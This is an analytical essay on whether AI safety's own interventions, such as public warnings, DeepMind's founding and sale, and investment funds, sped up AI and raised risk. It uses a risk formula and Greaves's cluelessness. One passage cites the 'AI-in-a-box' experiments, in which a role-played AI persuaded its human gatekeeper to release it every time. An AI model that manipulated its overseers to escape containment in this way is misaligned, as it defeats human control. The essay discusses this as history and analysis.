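# Did AI Safety's Own Interventions Backfire? Disputed Cases as Evidence of Sign Error

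## What a sign error is and what it takes to score one

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. It began around 2000 as the concern of a few people writing online and grew over two decades into a field with its own institutes, funders and careers. People in the field helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that now lead AI development. They developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly, which companies then used to turn raw language models into chatbots. They also warned, years before most computer scientists took the idea seriously, that machines might one day outthink people, and some of those who listened invested in building such machines.

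The people behind each of these moves wanted to lower the risk. Others in the field, and some of those same people, now argue that one or more of the moves raised it. They disagree about the direction of the effect, which is more basic than its size.

### Sign, counterfactual and hindsight

The *sign* of an intervention is positive if its total effect on the stated goal was good, and negative if that effect was bad. The effect is measured against the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the intervention, and not against conditions beforehand. Founding a laboratory can still have a positive sign even if danger rises for the next ten years, provided the danger would have risen further without it.

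A *sign error* is judging an intervention beneficial when its total effect is harmful, or the reverse. A funder who overestimates how much good a grant will do wastes some money, but one who mistakes a harmful grant for a beneficial one would have done better not to fund it.

People can make the judgement *ex ante*, by what anyone could know at the time, or *ex post*, by what followed, and the two judgements can differ. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), compares building very powerful AI to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the untreated disease kills 60 in 100 such patients within a year, while the operation kills 5 in 100 and cures the rest. The patient chooses the operation and dies during it. Ex post, the sign was negative, because without surgery the patient would probably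 have lived for at least some months. Ex ante, the operation was the right choice, and a surgeon should recommend it to every such patient, so nobody made an error of judgement. Persuading someone with a healthy heart to have the same operation would be an error of judgement even if that person recovered well.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) makes this distinction more exact. One act is *objectively* better than another if its actual consequences are better, and *subjectively* better if its expected value is higher, given the agent's beliefs at the time of the decision. Disputes about AI safety's record mix the two. "RLHF led to ChatGPT" is a claim about consequences, while "They should have seen it coming" is a claim about judgement and needs separate evidence. Only the claim about judgement bears on how far to trust the same people next time, which is the concern of a pessimistic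 induction (an argument from past reversals to distrust of present views).

### The field and its plan

"The field" refers to several overlapping groups that often disagreed. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It worked mostly on mathematical theory. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Effective altruism is a broader movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and many of them chose to focus on AI risk.

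Most of the large grants came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced the new name, it reported giving over $4 billion with Tuna and Moskovitz across all causes and said its work on AI safety began in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

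*What just happened?*, a critical history by former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo (2026), sums up the plan these groups shared as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". *Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, and *alignment* is making them pursue what their developers or users intend. The plan was to get alignment far enough along before capabilities became dangerous. It applies Bostrom's older idea of differential technological development, which is to hold back the technologies that raise existential risk and bring forward the ones that lower it (quoted in the forum essay *Differential technological development*).

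Ngo thinks this plan had little influence on MIRI's research and became central only as effective altruists brought in the habit of justifying each line of work by its expected consequences. The plan still has supporters. In *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

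The plan is hard to act on because a single piece of work often advances both alignment and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Judging such work means asking whether it advanced alignment more than capabilities, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

### The yardstick

To charge people with a sign error is to claim that they defeated their own purpose, so the charge needs a stated goal, and it is fair to judge them by that goal. The AI safety field's stated goal was to lower the chance of catastrophe, so sign errors can be measured in terms of that risk.

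*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time. Postponing the same catastrophe from 2035 to 2045 therefore does not lower the total. Delay reduces total risk only if people use the time to make the catastrophe less likely.

On another yardstick the verdicts can change. Bostrom's paper asks what is best for people now alive, a *person-affecting* standard, and leaves aside the *impersonal* one, which also counts everyone who might live later. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, then launching raises life expectancy whenever

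(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. Even here sooner is not always better. When Bostrom lets safety research lower the risk over time, it is often worth waiting, though usually for a single-digit number of years. But with 170,000 people dying every day, a founder who brought powerful AI forward by a year could plausibly claim to have done good by this standard while having raised the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The quarrel between them is partly over what to count, and no evidence about any laboratory's effects would settle that part.

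### A scoring formula

With risk as the unit, the main considerations fit on one line:

**change in risk = *r* × *m* − *b***

Here *m* is the *acceleration*, the number of months by which the intervention brought powerful AI forward. Each of those months adds *r* percentage points of risk, because people have less time to prepare. The intervention's safety gains removed *b* percentage points of risk. A positive result means the intervention raised the risk.

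If each month of acceleration adds 0.05 percentage points of risk and the safety gains remove 0.5, the two effects cancel at *m* = *b* / *r* = 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 months. An intervention that brought powerful AI forward by four months would have lowered the risk by 0.3 points (0.2 − 0.5). With the same safety gains, one that brought it forward by eighteen months would have raised the risk by 0.4 points (0.9 − 0.5). Someone can therefore accurately describe a real and valuable safety result without showing that the work behind it lowered the risk overall.

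Both *m* and *b* are differences from the counterfactual, so *replaceability* matters. If a rival would have released the same product five months later, the release sped things up by at most five months, however large the boom that followed. The same discount applies to safety gains that somebody else would soon have produced. There may also be an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that would allow a sudden jump later. In that case, some early acceleration might do little harm or even help.

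The formula is crude in other ways. It gives every lost month the same weight, although losing a month when ten people work on alignment is hardly the same as losing one when a thousand do. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people can't make up for lost years. The formula has no separate term for who gets to powerful AI first or their attitude to safety, so both have to be included, roughly, in *b*.

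Open Philanthropy made a similar calculation in 2015. In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) started from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Their median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with 5 points of that coming from AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, come to about 0.164 points a year. Beckstead assumed that safe advanced AI would make those other dangers negligible, so each year of speed-up would remove 0.164 points of risk. But if twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each year of research lost would add 0.125 points. On these assumptions, speeding up AI by a year slightly reduces the total risk, by about 0.04 points.

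Beckstead did not rely on this calculation. He had little confidence in the survey's numbers and called the net effect unclear. If fifteen years of research would halve the risk instead of twenty, the risk added by a lost year rises to 0.167 points and the net effect changes sign. Nobody in 2015 could tell which figure was right, and probably nobody can now.

### Which terms anyone can observe

Of the three terms, *m* comes closest to being observable. There are records of when companies formed, when products came out and how much money arrived afterwards. Estimating *m* also requires knowing when the same things would have happened otherwise. Historians can narrow that down, for instance by finding out what rivals had already built and were holding back.

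For *b*, we can observe who did the safety work, whether companies adopted it, and whether it fixed the problem it was meant to fix. We can only guess how many percentage points it changed the risk of catastrophe. Coefficient Giving similarly acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness calculations are less informative for its own grants when the final goal is very hard to measure, as with reducing the risk of a catastrophe from bioterrorism. In those cases it uses intermediate goals as *proxies*, measurable things that stand in for the outcome.

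Nobody can observe *r*, and informed estimates of it differ widely. Beckstead's illustration implies about 0.01 points a month, before subtracting the other dangers that earlier AI would remove. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt 2025) puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if governments cooperate and secure about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no effort. Dividing the 68-point gap by 120 months gives about 0.57 points a month. That is surely too high an estimate of *r*, because the two plans differ in money and political will as well as time, and a takeover is not quite the same as extinction. Still, in the example above with *b* at 0.5, replacing the lower figure with the higher one cuts the break-even from four years to less than one month.

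Individual judgements of the risk are no steadier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The smallest drop consistent with those ranges is 32 percentage points, which is 64 times the safety gain in the worked example.

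Waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe would not settle the question either, because there will be only one outcome. If an intervention changed the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, that outcome would be almost no evidence of whether the intervention raised or lowered it. So when people say that an intervention "turned out" badly, they nearly always mean that it sped up AI or that the promised safety gains did not arrive. Both can be true and well documented while *r* remains a matter of judgement.

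In his history, Ngo argues that alignment researchers did the opposite of what their plan called for, but he declines to say that the acceleration was bad for the world, because that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he does not trust himself to do. He also warns that with so many free terms, a person who wants a prestigious job can usually find a story about the future in which taking it reduces risk.

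### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* is having no sound basis for saying whether an act's total long-run effect is good or bad. If every act left people clueless, scoring anything would be pointless. Greaves argues that this worry is unfounded in one kind of case and serious in another.

Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both your journeys and delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people conceive a different child that evening from the one they would have had, which could lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century. But for every story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation and the lady's safe crossing decides whether you should help. This is called *simple* cluelessness,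 and Greaves thinks it is harmless.

In *complex* cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be substantially better, quite different kinds of reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Giving the two possibilities equal odds would be arbitrary, because the arguments on one side don't correspond to those on the other.

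Founding a safety-minded AI company looks like the bednets case. It might put careful people in charge of a dangerous technology, and it might start a race. Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in such a position should hold a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, and is clueless when the assignments differ on which act is better. Under the formula, an intervention with six months of acceleration and safety gains of 0.5 points lowers the risk by 0.44 points if *r* is 0.01 and raises it by 2.9 points if *r* is 0.57. If both values were reasonable at the time, then under the most permissive decision rule Greaves considers, both going ahead and holding back were allowed, and an ex ante charge of sign error fails whatever happened next.

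This is disputed. Greaves allows that the right response may be to settle on one's best probabilities and act on them. There would then be an ex ante answer, though it could differ from person to person. By contrast, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases does not hold and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Some cases are easier to score because the sign stops depending on *r* when another term is close to zero. If *m* is zero, any safety gain makes the sign positive. If *b* is zero and lost time does add risk, any acceleration makes it negative. In much of the argument over the six cases below, defenders claim that *m* is zero because somebody else would have done the same thing anyway, and critics claim that *b* is zero because the safety gains never came.

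| Date | Case | Hoped-for safety gain (*b*) | Alleged acceleration (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s to 2014 | Public warnings about advanced AI | Researchers and funders take up the problem early | The warnings attract founders and investors to AI |
| 2010 and 2014 | DeepMind's founding and its sale to Google | People who worry about the risk lead the work | A well-funded push for human-level AI starts sooner |
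| 2015 | OpenAI's founding | A counterweight to Google | A second competitor turns the work into a race |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | A board seat and influence over safety | Money and credibility for a company in the race |
| 2017 to 2022 | RLHF, from first experiments to ChatGPT | Models that do what people want | Chatbots good enough to set off an investment boom |
| 2021 | Anthropic's founding | Safety research on the most capable models | Another competitor at the frontier |

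## Early warnings about AI and the investment they attracted

The warnings are the oldest of the six cases. Their hoped-for benefit and their alleged harm both depended on people believing them. Persuading people that a machine might one day destroy humanity also means persuading them that engineers could build such a machine. Some of those persuaded went to work on safety, while others decided that careful people like themselves should build the machine first.

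### How a warning recruits builders

Yudkowsky, and later Bostrom, argued publicly that, roughly, machines could become far more intelligent than people, and the first to do so may gain enough power to settle the future for everybody. Unless its makers had solved some hard problems beforehand, they argued, its goals would not be ours and humanity would lose. Both wanted readers to conclude that those problems need work now. But the claims about intelligence and power also make building such a machine attractive, and readers who think highly of their own caution can treat the danger as a reason to hurry.

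The earliest people to warn about AI had first set out to build it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the 2000 to 2006 mission of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

Bostrom described a closely related danger in *Information Hazards* (2011), before he wrote his best-known book. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. One type is the *idea hazard*, a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. A capable developer who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Another is the *attention hazard*, where drawing attention to an especially potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already public.

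Drawing attention to a danger can help an adversary, who must search through countless ways to do harm, most of which would achieve little. If defenders spend their time discussing viral attacks, the adversary can infer that viruses are a promising place to look. The better defenders are at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their discussions become to the adversary. Bostrom therefore rejected the defence that an idea already in print can do no further harm. He suggested the amount of "buzz" around an idea as one sign of how much can still be gained from pursuing it.

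Superhuman AI partly fits this description. The mathematician I. J. Good had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, so by 2014 the idea was already public and a new book could only make it more prominent. The fit is weaker because Bostrom's main examples involve an enemy, while the people who founded AI companies after hearing the warnings mostly agreed with them. But founders and investors also have to search through thousands of projects, and a persuasive argument that one will matter more than all the others shortens that search considerably.

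Bostrom also described a *signalling hazard*, in which able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. He worried that this would leave important research undone. When an Oxford philosopher publishes a serious book on superintelligence, people who want to work on safety have less reason to fear this, but so do people who want to raise money to build general AI.

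The danger had a name by 2011, and the person who named it acknowledged that studying existential risk might do more harm than good. He wrote that "one likes to believe" such work reduces risk on balance, but this was a hope he didn't support with a calculation. He also argued that silence might not be safer, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often make people more curious about it. Whether it was an error to go ahead despite a foreseen hazard depends partly on what else the warnings achieved.

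### What Musk and Altman wrote after *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. On 3 August, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second post, he hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader" (the small program that starts a bigger one) for digital superintelligence, but thought it increasingly probable that they were. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both posts.

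The posts also drew attention to safety research. *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), noted that press reports on Musk's post had named CSER and Bostrom's institute in Oxford as two of the few places studying the problem. Bostrom was also on CSER's board. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that by October Musk was saying governments should begin to regulate AI. According to the same article, he had also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, an earlier popular book on the danger, so Bostrom was not his only source.

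Musk invested some of his money in AI before *Superintelligence* appeared, so the book can't have prompted it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* pointed out that he had already invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that wanted to build a single architecture with human-level vision, language and motor control. In a CNBC interview that June, Musk said he was not after a return but wanted to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. This is a fairly pure example of someone funding a technology because he worried about it. Earlier warnings may have reached him, but the posts of August 2014 are no evidence of that.

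The record for Sam Altman is fuller. In early 2015 he was president of Y Combinator, which funds young companies, and had not yet started an AI laboratory. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that the machine might wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing another goal that needed the same resources, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He called Bostrom's "excellent" book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

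In the second post, which a LessWrong user reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman called for regulation by a new US government agency and similar rules in every other country. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond some threshold, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let third parties review parts of the code. He wanted plenty of funding for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research, and rules that would slow innovation as little as possible.

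Altman wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman machine would be very important. That argument leads easily to the question of who the good guys are. By the end of the year, Altman and Musk had announced their own laboratory, OpenAI.

Altman plainly knew the field's arguments when he wrote this, before he had a company to defend. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI; Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy; and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He also cited the "AI-in-a-box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out, as a reason to expect humans to be the weak link in any safeguard. Timelines Wiki lists three of these experiments between 2002 and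 2005, and the gatekeeper gave in every time.

The posts also give other reasons for Altman's interest in AI. He had studied in Stanford's AI lab, where his adviser was excited by brain research suggesting that a single algorithm might underlie all intelligence. In a footnote, he wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had done better than he expected at captioning photographs and playing unfamiliar video games. The posts are good evidence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky shaped how Altman thought about the danger, but much weaker evidence that he would have stayed out of AI without them.

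The word "superintelligence" then became less common for some years. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), the word did not appear on OpenAI's official blog until 2023.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

Altman made a much stronger claim about influence in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might one day "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" (quoted in Digital Wala India, *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, 2023). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In the same post, Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people would discuss the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

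Altman's claims are not equally reliable. He helped decide to start OpenAI, so he knew about that firsthand, but others knew more than he did about DeepMind's funding. His phrase "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally, because other people invented the methods and built the systems. He was also writing eight years after the events, and Yudkowsky had by then become one of OpenAI's harshest critics. Digital Wala India says Altman may have been trolling. Later that month, Yudkowsky said on a podcast that he had cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created.

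Even so, Altman volunteered that a warning had helped bring his company into being, which is about as direct as evidence of influence gets. He did not concede that this was bad. In a follow-up, he explained his remark about the Nobel prize by saying that the safest future is probably one where AGI comes soon and then improves slowly. In the formula *r* × *m* − *b*, he agrees with the critics that *m* was above zero but thinks *r* may be negative, in which case each month of acceleration would remove some risk. The two men can therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was harmful.

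### *Situational Awareness* and its fund

A more recent warning was linked to an investment fund. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than its overseers. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He extrapolated the combined recent growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He wrote that AI systems might then automate AI research and soon reach superintelligence. He argued that nobody yet had a reliable way to control such systems and that the companies were doing far too little to keep their secrets from China.

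Aschenbrenner's essays also forecast that companies would build computing clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually a trillion, that would need enormous amounts of chips and electricity. He started an investment firm with the same name as the essays and broadly the same thesis. Its first backers included Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who had also read drafts of Altman's posts in 2015. The firm's regulatory filings in 2025 showed positions in the chipmaker Intel and the data centre operator Core Scientific.

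In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes a $400 million investment by the fund as an attempt to break an important bottleneck in chip production. He gives it as an example of people from AI safety "homing in on the most acceleratory investments".

The link between the warning and the money is clear in this case because one man was behind both. The effect on AI is less clear. When a fund buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives nothing, and the purchase speeds up AI only if it raises the share price enough to make new capital cheaper. Money that pays for new production can speed up AI more directly, but $400 million is small beside total AI investment. Ngo cites figures in which that investment made up 39% of US economic growth, after inflation, in the first nine months of 2025. A modest sum can still have a large effect if a shortage of one part is all that limits factories'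 output. Spending it on that part can raise the output of the whole industry, while spending it elsewhere would do almost nothing.

Another investor would probably have paid for the same production eventually, as a defender of the fund can argue, because profitable opportunities attract money. But the fund exists to see what AI will need before other investors do. If it does this well and pays for new capacity, that capacity arrives earlier than it otherwise would, by roughly the length of the fund's lead over the market. If it has no such lead, its investors are paying for an advantage it doesn't have, but the fund is largely harmless in this respect.

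### What the warnings may have gained

The case in favor of the early warnings includes the growth of a research field that hardly existed before. Timelines Wiki records the founding of its institutions, from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to CSER in 2013, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in Washington with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Some of the support for this field came from the same people whose interest in AI raises the concern about backfire. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research in 2015, the year he helped start OpenAI.

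The creation of a safety field is the best-supported benefit of the early warnings, because the early institutes were founded before there were any alarming AI systems to react to. In 2005 no program could hold a real conversation, and the people who set up a research institute to study AI risks did so because an argument had persuaded them. Other people might have made the same argument later.

The effect of early warnings is harder to isolate after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Timelines Wiki describes much greater government involvement in 2023. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration at a summit in Bletchley Park. ChatGPT, which millions of people had tried, surely did more to alarm ministers than a philosophy book. However, the Future of Life Institute organised the open letter that began that year's calls for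 a pause, and could do so within four months of ChatGPT's launch because it had existed since 2014.

Employee protest, public opinion and proposals in Congress might also count as benefits of the warnings. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It listed human extinction among the possible dangers and asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Seeing the work from the inside may have been enough to worry the signatories. But Ngo describes two of them, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, as alignment-motivated researchers, so the warnings probably contributed to the letter. However, the warnings may also be the reason some of the signatories' employers exist.

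Public opinion is weaker evidence. *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (Pew Research Center, 2023) found that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's increased use, up from 38% in December 2022. Those who gave the early warnings wanted this kind of public concern. But someone who fears for their job or dislikes fake videos can give the same answer as someone who fears extinction, and most adults have had far more contact with AI products than with anything Bostrom wrote.

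In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems and bar developers from deploying such systems without taking part. Neither proposal does much to reduce the risk unless Congress passes it.

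The proposals resemble Altman's 2015 request for a regulator, regular checks on capabilities and outside review. This doesn't prove that they came from his, since anyone regulating a dangerous technology might think of inspections. But it suggests one plausible contribution of the warnings, which is that people had worked out what action might look like years before politicians wanted to act. That work was available when AI's own progress created the demand.

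### Applying the same discount to both sides

Critics and defenders of the early warnings can both argue that AI's progress would have had the same effects on its own. Critics can say that chatbots would have frightened voters without Bostrom, so the warnings deserve little credit for the polls and the bills. Defenders can say that impressive results from neural networks would have attracted investors without Yudkowsky, so the warnings deserve little blame for the boom. Anyone who discounts the benefits for this reason has to discount the harm too, or explain why investors needed persuading and voters did not.

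Such an explanation is possible. A few investors acting on a prospect are enough to start a company, whereas legislation usually needs many people to be worried at once. A warning that convinced only a handful of rich technologists in 2014 could have sped up AI for years before it changed any votes.

Calendar dates can also make the warnings look more helpful than they were. Suppose they brought a regulatory bill forward from 2028 to 2026, but also brought each new generation of AI forward by two years. Congress would then face the same models at the same stage of its deliberations as in 2028, and nothing would be gained by having the bill earlier. For the warnings to have helped, people must have become better prepared *relative to what AI could do*. Safety research from before 2014 may well meet that standard, because some of it preceded the companies that the warnings allegedly inspired.

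The warnings had the most effect on both investment and safety research when AI had achieved the least. In 2010 few investors would consider a company trying to build human-level intelligence, and few academics would study the dangers of building it. A small number of people who took the prospect seriously could therefore make a large difference to both, and three of them founded DeepMind that year.

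## The founding of DeepMind and its sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and Suleyman had worked in charity and policy. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was the main source of the company's concern about catastrophe.

Legg was warning people about advanced AI before he set out to build it. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, Wood (2009) described a talk that Legg gave to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. The last slide presented a vision of the early 2020s that Legg called the "Halloween Scenario". Legg co-founded DeepMind within about a year of the talk.

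### Investors from the Singularity Summit

Legg's contacts among people worried about AI also led the company to its first well-known investor, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. In the same account, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had prepared for a year to meet him. At a party in Thiel's house, he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider.

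Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind to Thiel. So Altman was right in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding. The introduction may not have mattered much, because someone who had prepared for a year to meet Thiel would probably have found another way to meet him. But Hagey argues that Yudkowsky had strongly influenced Thiel's early AI investments. If so, Yudkowsky contributed more by making Thiel willing to listen than by helping with the introduction.

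Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, also came to AI through Yudkowsky. The two men talked for four hours in an airport restaurant in San Francisco in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). In a comment reproduced in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn said that he missed DeepMind's first investment round, but that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

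In a 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, Tallinn said he invested in AI companies to bring people who worried about AI together with people who were building it. He joked that he invested so that he could "hang around in their kitchens" talking about the dangers, and said he had literally done this.

Tallinn's other reason for investing was to replace the investors who would push hardest for profit. He believed the companies would get funding with or without him. Venture capital firms invest other people's money, often from pension funds and endowments, and those people can sue a firm that puts something else ahead of profit. Tallinn was investing his own money, so he could let founders turn down a profitable but dangerous contract.

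That belief is less convincing for DeepMind than for later AI companies. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's history, says that money became tight after the first few years. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. If money was scarce, Tallinn's fund was helping to keep the company going as well as taking the place of a worse investor. Otherwise, he did little to speed up AI, but his 1% stake also gave him little influence over the company.

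Any influence Tallinn had through his shares ended in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind. In 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He complained that AI companies were privately concerned about the risk but publicly avoided any steps to address it.

### A lead to spend on safety

Hassabis planned to make AI safer by building it first. Tallinn said on the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that the plan was for DeepMind to develop a "comfortable lead" over everyone else, then at some point stop and use the time to make the situation safer. Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought the best chance of safe AI was a *singleton*, here meaning a single project with no serious rival. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, like the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico.

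In 2009, Legg had instead favoured an organisation that would back several promising teams, drop the ones that made no progress, and develop general safety ideas in the background. When one team began to get close, the organisation would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible. He thought betting everything on one tightly controlled project would almost certainly fail. But both plans put off much of the safety work until somebody had a nearly finished system, so both needed time at the end to do it.

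An example with invented dates shows why a lead could help. Suppose other developers would reach dangerous AI in 2040, while DeepMind could get just short of it by 2035. DeepMind could stop there for up to five years without anyone overtaking it. Dangerous AI would arrive no sooner than it would have without DeepMind, and careful people would have five years to study a nearly finished system, which is probably worth more than five years of theorising in advance.

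Now suppose that DeepMind's early successes attract money and talent to its competitors, who reach dangerous AI in 2036 instead. DeepMind's lead is then only one year, and everyone else has four fewer years to prepare. The same research programme can therefore reduce the risk or increase it, depending on how much it speeds up competitors. It also matters whether the people who want to stop have the power to do so and still want to when the time comes.

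In public remarks quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, Hassabis suggested that it might be best to pause improvements in performance as superintelligence got closer. Researchers could then analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove things about them mathematically. Hassabis had discussed this with the mathematician Terence Tao.

In an interview for Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby said critics see Hassabis as so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. He added that this is normal for successful founders. That may well be true, but a plan that requires the winner to stop just before the finish is unusually demanding for someone who loves winning.

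### What the founders gave up to Google

Hassabis was not enthusiastic about selling to Google. According to *Book review*, he sold largely because he disliked spending time on fundraising and because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down after finding that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, already an investor in DeepMind, also tried to buy it. He may have helped bring about the sale to Google by boasting of his investment to Google co-founder Larry Page.

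The founders tried to keep some control over how Google would use their work. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, which Suleyman pushed for harder than the others. Mallaby describes a 2015 meeting of the board at Musk's company SpaceX. Hassabis invited Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's words, used what they heard to "double-cross him" by helping to start OpenAI. There is no public record of the board restraining Google.

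Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to make DeepMind independent again. Axios reports from Mallaby's book that they persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and that their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the company go. Google kept the company and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined unit now builds Google's commercial models.

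Within a few years of the sale, the founders no longer had the legal power to carry out the last step of their plan. They could argue for a pause inside Google, but its senior management could overrule them. Google answers to shareholders, most of whom, unlike Tallinn, invest for profit.

The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. This was harder to see in 2014, when Thiel had stopped investing and no company like DeepMind had yet raised money on that scale. An independent DeepMind with too few computers could have lost the lead its plan depended on. But this defence only shows that selling may have been the better of two bad options, because the plan also required the freedom to stop, and in 2014 the founders couldn't find a way to have both.

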